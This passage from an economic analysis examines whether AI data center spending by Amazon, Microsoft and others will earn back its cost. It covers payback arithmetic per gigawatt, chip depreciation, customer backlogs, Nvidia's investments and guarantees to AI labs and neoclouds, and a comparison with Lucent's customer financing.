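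Competition can wipe out a business's gain from AI. Suppose the insurer's rivals buy the same agent, and all the insurers cut their prices until customers receive the whole $30. The insurer's profit is then back where it started. It keeps paying the lab $100 a year because without the agent it would still have to match its rivals' prices, and would earn $30 less than before anyone had AI. AI would be useful in this case, and the lab might well make money, but the businesses buying it would be no better off.

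This affects how to interpret the rapid growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers. Returning customers have tried the product, so their spending is much better evidence that they value it than a first purchase would be. But a bill can grow because agents use more tokens for the same job. Buyers can also misjudge the benefit. The developers in METR's first experiment believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. And a customer can be right to spend more even if it doesn't earn more, like the insurer once its rivals have the same agent.

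## Do the data centers earn back what they cost?

The data centers may well earn back their cost over several years, provided customers keep paying close to today's prices for compute. But the accounts of Amazon and Microsoft do not support Huang's remark that the money comes back in less than a year. Both companies have more demand than they can meet and fast-growing cloud businesses, but they are spending far more each year than the added capacity brings in.

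Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026. To recover that money in the new equipment's first year, they would need the equipment to bring in that much extra cash after running costs. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which took well over a decade to build, had combined annualized revenue of about $317 billion in the autumn.

### Growth, margins and cash

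The results of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are some of the best evidence for Huang's claim that more compute brings more profit. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, their fastest growth in nearly five years, and that operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. After subtracting depreciation on the equipment in use, AWS kept about 39 cents of each dollar of sales, up from about 35 cents a year earlier.

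Amazon's cash flow is much weaker. In the twelve months to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment. Free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon's shares fell 7% after the results (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The company expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, though that includes robots and satellites as well as data centers. It expected to spend significantly more in 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

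Revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew even faster, rising 48% to $33.2 billion in the same quarter (Bishop, 2026). But the gross margin on Microsoft's whole cloud business, which includes Office subscriptions, slipped from 67% in the last quarter of 2025 to 65% in the second quarter of 2026. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) blamed the decline from a year earlier on Azure's growing share of sales and on spending on AI infrastructure. Kress's statement that hyperscalers' margins were widening therefore fits AWS better than Microsoft's cloud.

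Microsoft can still pay for its expansion out of its own cash. Its free cash flow was $19.6 billion in the second quarter, and in October it expected free cash flow to stay positive for the fiscal year to June 2027, according to 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026). Finance leases help a little, because they spread the cost of a site over many years instead of reducing free cash flow by the full amount at the start. Microsoft took on $5.6 billion of these leases in the second quarter, mostly for large data center sites.

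Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought more than $51 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter and burned through more cash, D'Innocenzio reports. Meta said it would spend as much as $145 billion in 2026. Herrera (2026) adds in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Meta's cash had turned negative, presumably meaning its free cash flow. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its AI spending could pay off through better-targeted ads even if it never sold access to its models.

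A company pays for a data center before it collects any rent, so even a good investment can make free cash flow negative at first. The return depends on how much extra cash follows. In the twelve months to September 2025, Amazon spent about $116 billion on property and equipment. Over the next twelve months, its operations brought in $37.6 billion more than they had the year before. If the earlier purchases produced that whole increase, they would pay for themselves in about three years.

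This estimate is crude. Some of the $116 billion went on warehouses or on data centers that had not opened yet, so a working data center may earn back its cost sooner. But the estimate may also be too optimistic, because some of the extra cash came from higher retail profits and from equipment Amazon bought later. Still, if data centers typically earned back their cost within a year, Amazon's yearly cash flow should have risen by much more than $37.6 billion.

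### Whose promises make up the backlog?

Cloud companies defend their spending by pointing to contracts they have already signed. 鲍 reports that AWS had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September, more than double that of a year earlier. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73% in a year but slightly lower than in June. Both companies still have to pay for the equipment and electricity to fulfill these contracts.

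OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January, or roughly $280 billion. On that month's earnings call, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told an analyst that the other 55%, about $350 billion, came from a wide range of customers and was growing 28% a year. By July the backlog had grown 84% in a year, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. Those rates imply that OpenAI still made up at least 32% of the backlog.

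Microsoft also said in July that customers other than frontier labs had supplied nearly 90% of its cloud revenue over the past year. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of the company's filings. The two figures can both be right, because most of Microsoft's cloud revenue comes from things like Office subscriptions and ordinary computing. The 70% is more relevant to whether the AI data centers will pay for themselves, since Office customers were already paying before Microsoft built those centers.

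Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is also increasing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the third quarter. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than the company made from Xbox or from search and advertising. In the fiscal year to June, the figure was $24.1 billion. Some of this money is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for compute.

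OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI was also buying more, so the increase does not mean it had trouble paying.

Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the compute. A contract like this protects Microsoft from a fall in the price of compute, but only while Anthropic can pay.

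### How long does a gigawatt take to pay for itself?

Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt leaves about $20 billion for the building, power equipment and everything else that Nvidia does not supply. He told analysts that a gigawatt had cost about $30 billion five years earlier. The owner of a new one therefore has to earn twice as much per year as before to recover the money equally fast. The calculation is simple:

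payback in years = cost ÷ (yearly revenue − yearly running costs)

Electricity is a small part of the running costs. A gigawatt of continuous power comes to 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $0.7 billion at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose staff, repairs and everything else bring the total running costs to $3 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue from one gigawatt | Left after running costs | Payback on $60 billion |
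|---|---|---|
| $63 billion | $60 billion | 1 year |
| $33 billion | $30 billion | 2 years |
| $18 billion | $15 billion | 4 years |
| $13 billion | $10 billion | 6 years |

So each gigawatt would have to bring in more than $63 billion of revenue to pay for itself in less than a year. The $50 billion data centers Huang mentioned when he made the remark would each need more than $53 billion.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate based on actual revenue. The company added a gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter, and its cloud revenue was $4.6 billion higher in the third, or $18.4 billion a year. If the new gigawatt produced all of that increase and cost $60 billion, the payback would take about four years.

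This estimate could easily be far off. Some of the growth came from Office subscriptions and from capacity that Microsoft opened during the third quarter, so the new gigawatt may have earned less. Microsoft also reserves some of its AI chips for its own researchers, and those chips bring in no rent, so a gigawatt rented out in full might earn more. The equipment also probably cost less than Huang's figure, which assumes Vera Rubin. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt was $25 billion for the previous generation, compared with $40 billion for Vera Rubin. If the whole gigawatt cost $45 billion, the payback would be about three years.

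Vera Rubin could shorten the payback if customers pay far more for it. In May, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin would bring in up to ten times as much revenue as the previous generation. If a gigawatt of the older chips earns $18 billion a year, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at ten times the revenue would earn $180 billion and pay for itself in about four months. But that one gigawatt would have to earn more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in October, and it is hard to believe that the industry could sell many gigawatts at that price. Nvidia also began production shipments of Vera Rubin only in August 2026, so Huang cannot have heard about a Vera Rubin data center that had already earned back its cost.

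Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own AI chips, so they don't pay Nvidia's prices for all their hardware. Microsoft said in July that its Maia 200 delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware it was using. Cheaper chips shorten the payback period if customers will rent them at similar prices. Demand for Amazon's Trainium chips was so strong that the company planned to sell them outside its own cloud by the end of 2027.

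Amazon's forecast also implies a payback of more than a year. Jassy expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise its annualized revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion, an increase of some $177 billion. Amazon will spend well over $440 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, most of it on AWS. If AWS gets three quarters of that, its share will be at least $330 billion, or nearly two years of the added revenue even before running costs. Jassy said Amazon could afford this and that AWS could pass $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years.

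Huang did not say whose return he meant, and some people in the industry may get their money back within a year. Suppose an owner puts in only $3 billion and borrows the other $57 billion at 6% over six years. The loan payments come to about $11.6 billion a year. If the data center brings in $15 billion a year after running costs, the owner keeps $3.4 billion and recovers the $3 billion in about eleven months. The lenders, who put up 95% of the money, would wait six years to be fully repaid. They would rarely accept so small a stake from the owner unless a financially strong tenant or a company like Nvidia guaranteed the income.

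A lab that rents its compute can also get its money back quickly. Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter. But this is a return on rent, not on the cost of building the data center. If a gigawatt rents for $18.4 billion a year and lets the lab sell 1.72 times as much, a single company that owned both the lab and the data center would take in about $31.6 billion a year. Even that company would need about two years to recover the $60 billion cost of the data center, before paying any of the lab's researchers.

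Others have made claims like Huang's with as little detail. EconoTimes' *AI investors differ on whether spending will pay off* (2026) reports that an unnamed investor on a Yahoo Finance panel defended AI spending by saying the most efficient data centers were paying for themselves quickly. That may be true of the best data center, especially if it was cheap to build and opened during a shortage, but the industry will recover its spending only if the average one covers its cost too.

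### How long do the chips last?

A data center that takes four years to earn back its cost is a good investment if its chips earn rent for six years, but it loses money if they earn rent for only three. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years. On that schedule, the $40 billion of Nvidia equipment in a one-gigawatt data center adds $6.7 billion a year to its owner's costs. Spread over three years, it would add $13.3 billion a year.

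The table shows how much this affects the gigawatt that earns $18 billion and costs $3 billion to run. It spreads the remaining $20 billion of the cost over fifteen years, at $1.3 billion a year.

| Assumed life of the chips | Yearly depreciation on them | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 5 years | $8.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 4 years | $10.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
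| 3 years | $13.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

This choice is the subject of Burry's charge that big technology companies were hiding $176 billion of depreciation. The chips' assumed life affects reported profits but not cash, because the owner has already paid for them and customers pay the same rent either way. Payback depends on how long the rent continues. Over six years, the gigawatt in the example brings in $90 billion after running costs, more than the $60 billion it cost. If the chips become worthless after three years, it has brought in only $45 billion, and the owner has to spend about another $40 billion on new chips to keep collecting rent.

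Depreciating chips over three years instead of six would considerably reduce reported profits, even at a company as rich as Microsoft. *Bubble or Boom* (Sterling, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips. That is about $34 billion, or an annual expense of $5.7 billion over six years and $11.3 billion over three. For a full year of such purchases, the difference would be about $23 billion a year, or 15% of Microsoft's operating profit in its last fiscal year. This is an upper estimate, because some of the money buys ordinary processors, which usually stay useful for longer.

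The gap is so wide partly because spending is growing. If a company bought the same amount of equipment every year, its yearly depreciation charge would eventually be the same whether it assumed a six-year or a three-year life, because it would be writing off a sixth of each of six batches or a third of each of three. When purchases rise steeply, assuming a longer life pushes much of the cost into later years. Investors can therefore learn little about how long chips last from a boom year's profits.

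In January, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked Microsoft how investors could be sure that its servers would earn enough after the company's current contracts ended. Microsoft was depreciating the servers over six years, but its backlog of contracts lasted about two and a half years on average.

Hood answered that the average was misleading because it included many short contracts for Office and business software. Azure contracts ran longer. She first said that customers had already contracted for many of the new AI chips for "most of their useful life." She later said that chips for some of the largest customers were "sold for the entire useful life of the GPU" (the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI). Anthropic's six-and-a-half-year commitment to Microsoft is consistent with her account.

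This is a good answer to the worry about aging chips, because a lab that has agreed to a fixed rent for six years has to keep paying even when better chips come out. But the lab then bears the risk of being stuck with old equipment while its rivals rent new machines. Microsoft is safe only if the lab survives that competition, and OpenAI, the customer with the largest contract, was still making heavy losses.

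Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that software improvements let the company run even the newest AI models on its older machines. Hood said that margins on a chip improve as it ages, because Microsoft learns to run it more efficiently. Nvidia argued in August that its chips are durable because they can do every kind of AI work. An owner can train models on them first and later use them for less demanding jobs.

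This argument is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's advertising for Vera Rubin. Besides the 35-fold cut in the cost of a token, the company promised that Vera Rubin would produce 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra. If those figures held for ordinary work and customers could get as much Vera Rubin as they wanted, few would pay much for the older system. The faster each generation improves, the faster the previous one loses value, so once supply is plentiful, Nvidia cannot offer both enormous improvements and chips that hold their value for long.

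Nvidia expects owners to replace its chips. It said a site in Portsmouth, which is to supply OpenAI with 4.25 gigawatts, could go through several upgrades over 20 years. The land, power connection and building would stay in use, while the owner would pay for each new set of chips. If chips last six years, a 20-year site needs three replacement sets, and each starts a new payback period.

The evidence from 2026 mostly favors the companies, but the chip shortage makes it a weak test of Burry's claim. Customers were still paying substantial rents for older chips in November, as Duprey pointed out in reply to Burry, and the impairment charges that Microsoft described on its January and July calls came from its gaming business, not from AI hardware. But customers who cannot get new chips during a shortage will rent old ones, and a company writes down a chip only when it no longer expects the chip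 to earn back its remaining book value. One would therefore expect both the rents and the absence of write-downs even if Burry turned out to be right. His claim can be properly tested once customers can choose between old and new chips, and Gartner's warning of more than $3.5 trillion in write-downs by the end of 2030 concerns that later period.

### Chips waiting for electricity

Chips earn nothing until they have power. Sterling, citing Business Insider, describes internal emails from August in which Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks before it could install them, and about $3 billion more each month. An Amazon spokesperson said it is "best practice" to keep hardware near where it will be installed. Amazon has not disclosed how many racks are in storage or how long they have waited.

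The $5 billion is only about 2% of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026, and some waiting is normal. A company would rather receive chips before a building is ready than after, because the building can't earn anything until the last part arrives. However, $3 billion a month is about a sixth of Amazon's monthly capital spending. A wait of weeks for those racks would be ordinary logistics, but a wait of a year would use up one of the six years in which Amazon might hope to rent them out.

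Such a delay may not show up in profits for some time. Companies usually start to depreciate equipment when it is ready for use, so buying a rack that sits in a warehouse reduces free cash flow but not yet profit. The rack still loses value as newer chips come out.

Sterling reports that Morgan Stanley estimates data centers in the United States will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need. At Huang's prices, Nvidia's equipment for 32 gigawatts would cost about $1.3 trillion. Most buyers will presumably delay their orders rather than store equipment they can't power. Microsoft's third-quarter capital expenditure was lower than its forecast of more than $50 billion because data center capacity it had arranged with other companies arrived late. Over its last fiscal year, Microsoft nearly halved a delay it can control, the time between receiving AI chips and putting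 them to work in its largest regions.

Kress's statement that every cloud was using all of its Nvidia chips does not contradict this. She was talking about chips that cloud companies had installed, not those still in warehouses. A chip can also be fully rented without being busy, because the cloud company collects the same rent however much the tenant uses the chip.

A power shortage slows the installation of new chips, which keeps up the rent on old ones already running. But it also makes each megawatt more valuable, so an owner may retire a chip that still works to free its power for one that could earn more.

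### What happens when compute is no longer scarce?

In late 2026, "compute is revenue" was a fair description of the cloud business. Jassy said that customers took Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it. In January, Hood told analysts to think of Microsoft's forecast for Azure as a measure of how much capacity the company could allocate. Azure had grown 39% in the previous quarter. She said it would have grown more than 40% if Microsoft had given it all the AI chips that came online in the previous six months, instead of using some for its own products and research.

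The slogan holds because each added gigawatt sells at the going price. Once there is enough compute to meet demand at that price, the owner of a new gigawatt can find tenants only by charging less, and the owners of existing data centers soon have to match the lower price. Suppose an industry with ten gigawatts earns $18 billion from each, or $180 billion in total. An eleventh gigawatt opens, and rents fall by 10%, to $16.2 billion per gigawatt. The industry now has 10% more compute but earns $178.2 billion, slightly less than before.

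The company that built the eleventh gigawatt still gains $16.2 billion a year, while the loss falls on everyone who already had a data center. Each company can therefore have a good reason to keep building after the industry as a whole has stopped gaining from it. Cloud companies that wait also risk losing customers to rivals with spare capacity, so their decision to build is weaker evidence of a good return than it first appears.

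Data centers take much longer to earn back their cost if rents fall. If rent on the $60 billion, one-gigawatt data center drops by 30%, from $18 billion to $12.6 billion a year, the owner has $9.6 billion a year left after running costs. Earning back the $60 billion would then take more than six years, so the owner would recover it only if the chips lasted longer than Microsoft assumes.

The chips in a data center that opens in the middle of 2027 are supposed to last six years, but the shortage that Nvidia forecast covers only about the first half-year. A lot of capacity will arrive in the meantime. Microsoft expected to roughly double its capacity in two years, and Nvidia expected neoclouds to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 at the end of 2026. Kress expected hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, which would pay for more than 21 gigawatts at Huang's price if all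 of it went to data centers.

None of this shows that rents will fall. Demand may keep growing faster than supply, and cheaper compute would make more uses of AI worthwhile. One investor on the Yahoo Finance panel argued that the cost of producing tokens was falling faster than their price, so sellers' margins were growing. If labs can keep the difference, they can afford to keep paying high rents. But another panelist warned that companies with long-term debts could struggle if they got less for their computing power.

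Long contracts postpone the danger for owners who have them. Neoclouds and others that rent out machines by the hour or on short contracts would be the first to lose income if prices fell. Prices could fall a long way because the owner of an idle data center, like the lab with an idle machine, gains from any rent above running costs. Running costs in the example are $3 billion a year, so rents could drop by more than 80% before the owner would lose less by switching the machines off.

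## How much of the demand is financed by Nvidia and other investors?

Nvidia's investments in other companies could have paid for at most about a quarter of its sales in the six months to July 2026, and probably paid for much less. Venture capital funds and lenders supplied much more, though nobody publishes a total. Nvidia earns the same profit on a chip whoever finances it, but a sale financed by investors is weaker evidence that AI pays off.

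### Why the source of the money matters

The hypothetical lab that serves the insurer relies on investors to cover its losses. If the insurer cancels, the lab can still pay its rent for as long as investors keep funding it, so we can't tell from the cloud company's and the chipmaker's sales whether the insurer found the service worth buying.

A second problem is circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees customers who then buy its products. An outside investor gains only if the lab does well, but a chipmaker also earns a margin on the chips the lab buys, so it may fund a lab that nobody else would.

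The objection is only that Huang cannot use sales financed by Nvidia and other investors as proof that AI pays off. Such sales don't prove the opposite either, since most young companies rely on investors' money for a while, and carmakers routinely lend to their customers.

Nvidia supports its customers in five main ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays at first | Who bears the loss | When |
|---|---|---|---|
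| Shares in frontier labs | Nvidia | Nvidia, with the other shareholders | When the shares lose value |
| Minimum revenue for neoclouds | The neocloud and its lenders | Nvidia, up to the promised minimum | In any year when rents are too low |
| Ohio site for OpenAI | The site's owner and its lenders | Nvidia, up to $105 billion | If OpenAI defaults, from about 2028 |
| Credit support for another lab | Lenders or landlords | Nvidia, up to an undisclosed limit | If the lab stops paying |
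| Financing platforms | Clients of six investment firms | Mostly those clients | If borrowers default or equipment loses value |

### Shares in the labs

Kress said on Nvidia's August call that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. A lab can spend this money on anything, including salaries and other companies' chips. If the lab fails, its lenders must be repaid before Nvidia gets anything back.

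The labs are only part of Nvidia's holdings. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reported $99 billion in equity investments and $25 billion in promises of further investment. The $99 billion includes gains in the shares' value, so Nvidia spent less than that.

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion of revenue. If every dollar had come straight back as chip orders, Nvidia would have paid for 24% of its own sales. Much of the money cannot have come straight back, because OpenAI and Anthropic together still had about $260 billion in the autumn. But lenders may lend a company several dollars for each dollar its shareholders invest, so Nvidia's money may have made more sales possible than it paid for.

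### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker has paid out $12.5 billion, received $10 billion, and now owns part of the lab. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit whatever later happens to the lab.

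Whether this was a good deal depends on how well the lab does and what else the chipmaker could have done with the chips. The table ignores tax and overheads.

| Outcome for the lab | Value of the shares | Result if the chips had no other buyer | Result if another customer would have paid $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | $30 billion | Gain of $27.5 billion | Gain of $20 billion |
| Keeps its value | $10 billion | Gain of $7.5 billion | No difference |
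| Fails | Nothing | Loss of $2.5 billion | Loss of $10 billion |

A chipmaker with unsold chips risks only $2.5 billion for a chance to gain $27.5 billion, so it has a strong reason to fund even doubtful customers. If a chipmaker could sell every chip elsewhere, funding the lab's purchase would also cost it the $7.5 billion profit from those other sales, so it would risk the full $10 billion, like any other investor.

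Nvidia did not have enough chips to meet demand in 2026, so it had less reason than critics suggest to invest in customers to increase its own sales. If the shortage ends, it will have more reason to do so, and new investments in customers should worry investors more.

In practice, a lab also pays staff and rents machines from cloud companies, which spend only part of the rent on chips. If $4 billion of the $10 billion came back as orders and the lab then failed, the chipmaker would lose $7 billion even if it had no other use for the chips.

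### Minimum revenue for neoclouds

Lenders want neoclouds to have a long-term tenant. When a neocloud lacks one, Nvidia can fill that role for part of a data center by promising to pay for the capacity whether or not Nvidia uses it. In return, Nvidia gets a share of what the neocloud earns above the promised minimum. Kress said this lets Nvidia "get paid twice," first for the chips and then from the rent.

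These promises came to $36 billion in July and typically last six years. Nvidia's schedule shows the first sizable payments in fiscal 2028. A neocloud can take the capacity back at any time and rent it to someone who will pay more. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity.

Suppose Nvidia promises a neocloud $40 million a year for part of a data center. If other customers will pay $50 million, the neocloud rents to them, and Nvidia receives part of the extra $10 million. If they will pay only $25 million, the neocloud rents to Nvidia, which must pay the promised $40 million for capacity it could have rented for $25 million. Nvidia can use the machines for its own research, which reduces the loss if it needed them anyway.

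Rents are most likely to fall below the minimum when customers have more compute than they want. Nvidia would then lose money on the guarantees while its main business, selling chips, was also weakening.

Nvidia also guarantees $3.5 billion of some neoclouds' leases, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million to partly protect it. It has signed another $20 billion of leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. If no company takes them, Nvidia has to pay the rent for about fifteen years.

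The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for the businesses that buy its chips. The $170 billion is almost three times the total of the promises, guarantees and leases above, so it must include newer deals or other kinds of support.

Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reports that Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus, an Australian neocloud that tried and failed to go public. If public investors turned Firmus down and Nvidia then funded it, Firmus's next chip order would be little evidence of whether renting out compute is a good business. However, the share sale may have failed only because the market was bad that month.

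### Data centers for the labs

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI's planned site in Ohio. The August agreement covers 4.25 gigawatts and limits Nvidia's liability to $105 billion. In July the two companies had discussed a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion of financing for chips, for a 10-gigawatt campus, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026).

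SB Energy owns the site and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. According to Nvidia's filing, if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover specified parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments, but not the full cost of the site. This contradicts *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), which describes the guarantee as covering the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent.

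Builders will complete the campus in nine phases, the first in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which is roughly calendar 2028. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally starts only when the lease on that phase does. If the phases were equal, each would add about $11.7 billion to Nvidia's exposure. That exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating.

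In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects sales of $40 billion per gigawatt from its newest products, so 4.25 gigawatts would bring it about $170 billion, and more whenever OpenAI replaces the chips. The guarantee doesn't pay for the chips, so OpenAI or its backers still have to find the money, and Nvidia could be left with a large guarantee and fewer sales than it hoped for.

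Kress also promised "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of compute at another frontier lab. Such support makes lenders or landlords more willing to deal with the lab. She did not name the lab or say how much Nvidia could lose. At the same price, 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment would cost about $80 billion. Kress said the lab had already secured a substantial amount of other Nvidia capacity on its own credit, which suggests that some lenders or landlords would deal with it without Nvidia's support.

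### The $500 billion platforms

In August, Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to work on platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. The money has not been raised yet, and Nvidia warned that the memorandums might never lead to binding agreements.

The six firms would choose the projects and supply the money, so their clients would bear most of the losses. For some projects, Nvidia may guarantee a minimum value for part of the equipment or site. If it backed a quarter of the full $500 billion, the share that Zitron mocked, it would take on $125 billion of risk. The filing mentions only limited support for some projects, decided case by case.

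This kind of guarantee could cost Nvidia money even if every tenant paid its rent, because new chips might make the old ones nearly worthless. It also makes Nvidia's claims about how long its chips last more credible, since Nvidia would have to pay if those claims were wrong.

### Nvidia's exposure in October

As of 25 October 2026, Nvidia's finance commentary listed up to $118 billion of guarantees and $102 billion of lease and cloud commitments. Nvidia had made no payments under the guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This offers little reassurance about the Ohio site, because most of the guarantees there have not started.

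The two figures total $220 billion, about ten months of Nvidia's net income at its third-quarter rate. Nvidia is likely to lose far less than that. It would owe the full guarantees only if its partners defaulted on everything at the worst moment, and it can use or pass on much of the capacity it has agreed to rent. But a crash that triggered many of the guarantees would also cut Nvidia's profits, so the same sum could equal much more than ten months of income.

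Nvidia had $26.0 billion of multi-year cloud agreements in October 2025, according to the commentary for that quarter on Boardroom Alpha. By July 2026, its agreements for its own research and its promises to neoclouds totaled $65 billion.

Nvidia also gives its customers ordinary trade credit. Some customers with good credit ratings get between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. Tunguz pointed to the rise in the average wait for payment from 45 to 60 days. The wait had been 53 days in October 2025 before it fell to 45, so about half of the rise reversed that fall.

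Four direct customers each supplied between 11% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, or about half in total. Direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these figures don't show who finally pays for the chips. But Nvidia still depends heavily on a few companies paying their bills. In July, five customers owed 70% of the money it was due.

In November, Kress said Nvidia's guarantees take effect only once a project's financing, land, power and compute purchases are under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) applies these conditions to the Ohio site, though Kress may have been talking about neoclouds.

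She described them as a clarification of existing terms. She also said Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it wanted to help. Kress had reportedly resisted some of Huang's deals and was responsible for the cut in the Ohio guarantee.

These conditions protect Nvidia from paying for half-planned data centers, but not from the larger danger that a finished data center's tenant cannot pay.

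### Nvidia's reply

Kress raised the charge of circular financing herself in August and rejected it. She said the labs had proven technology and fast-growing demand, but were growing faster than their finances could support. According to Kress, they were too new to have the credit ratings that long leases require, so Nvidia was backing them with its own credit standing. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's involvement had nonetheless weighed on its share price.

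Her argument is strong for Anthropic, whose revenue from customers in the third quarter exceeded its entire compute bill. It is weaker for OpenAI, which lost much more money and whose revenue stopped growing in the autumn. Most of Nvidia's guarantees support OpenAI.

Kress also said that Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the same chips. If one lab fails while others thrive, the others would probably want its chips. But if labs fail because demand for AI has fallen, few companies would want the chips at a good price. The Ohio guarantee also covers rent and power, so Nvidia would need to find a new tenant for the site as well as a use for the chips.

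Kress expected the labs that need Nvidia's financial support to bring in only about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. The rest would come from customers with good credit ratings or customers that such companies backed. A quarter of the nearly $700 billion in sales that Nvidia then expected is about $175 billion, which is the value of the sales rather than the amount Nvidia would pay.

Sales to the supported labs account for a larger share of Nvidia's growth than of its revenue. According to EconoTimes, Kress estimated in November that the major labs would supply about 15% of data center revenue in 2026. That is roughly $60 billion. If sales to the supported labs rise from at most that amount to $175 billion, the increase will be at least $115 billion, or about 40% of the growth Nvidia forecast in August. This comparison is rough because the estimates may count labs' purchases through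 cloud companies differently.

Customers with good credit also depend on the labs. Microsoft can easily pay Nvidia, but OpenAI made up around a third of Microsoft's backlog in July. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would take the loss first, and Nvidia would later receive smaller orders.

### The comparison with Lucent

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, which made equipment for telephone networks. In the late 1990s, Lucent lent money to new telephone companies so they could buy its products. By September 2000, it had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers.

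One of these customers was Winstar, which provided wireless connections to office buildings. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases, and Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Many other young telephone companies failed around the same time because they all relied on investors who had stopped supplying money. Lucent's revenue more than halved in two years, even excluding the businesses it had spun off.

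| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees | $118 billion of guarantees |
| Revenue for the year | About $34 billion | About $424 billion, including a $130 billion forecast for the last quarter |
| Support as a share of revenue | 24% | 28% |
| Net income | About $1.2 billion for the year | $183 billion in nine months |
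| Time needed to earn the amount at risk | More than six years | About six months |

Nvidia and Lucent took similar risks relative to revenue. Nvidia's would look larger if they included its shares in customers or its promises to neoclouds. But Nvidia earns so much more on each sale that it could cover losses that would have crippled Lucent. Lucent also lent money directly, whereas most of Nvidia's guarantees will take effect only as builders finish the Ohio site.

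Much of the new fiber in the networks of 2000 carried no traffic, while Nvidia's chips were fully rented in 2026. This is the best reason to think the comparison fails, although the rentals only show demand from the companies renting the chips, which may be paying with investors' money.

Lucent was hurt by losing customers as well as by bad loans, and the same would be true of Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia lost its $175 billion of yearly sales to the labs it supports and could not sell the chips elsewhere. At a 75% gross margin, it would lose about $131 billion of gross profit a year, more than the maximum cost of all its guarantees.

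### Venture capital

Nvidia is only one of the labs' backers. Venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. If companies spend roughly 70% of that money on compute, as Kress said, their compute spending would be about $280 billion, far more than the $164 billion of data center products that Nvidia sold in about the same six months.

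The comparison makes the industry look more dependent on investors than it was, because companies don't spend money as soon as they raise it. Anthropic, for example, still had most of the money it had ever raised. Much of the venture money was a reserve for later years. Venture money also paid for cloud rent, other companies' chips and electricity, and some of it probably came from Nvidia.

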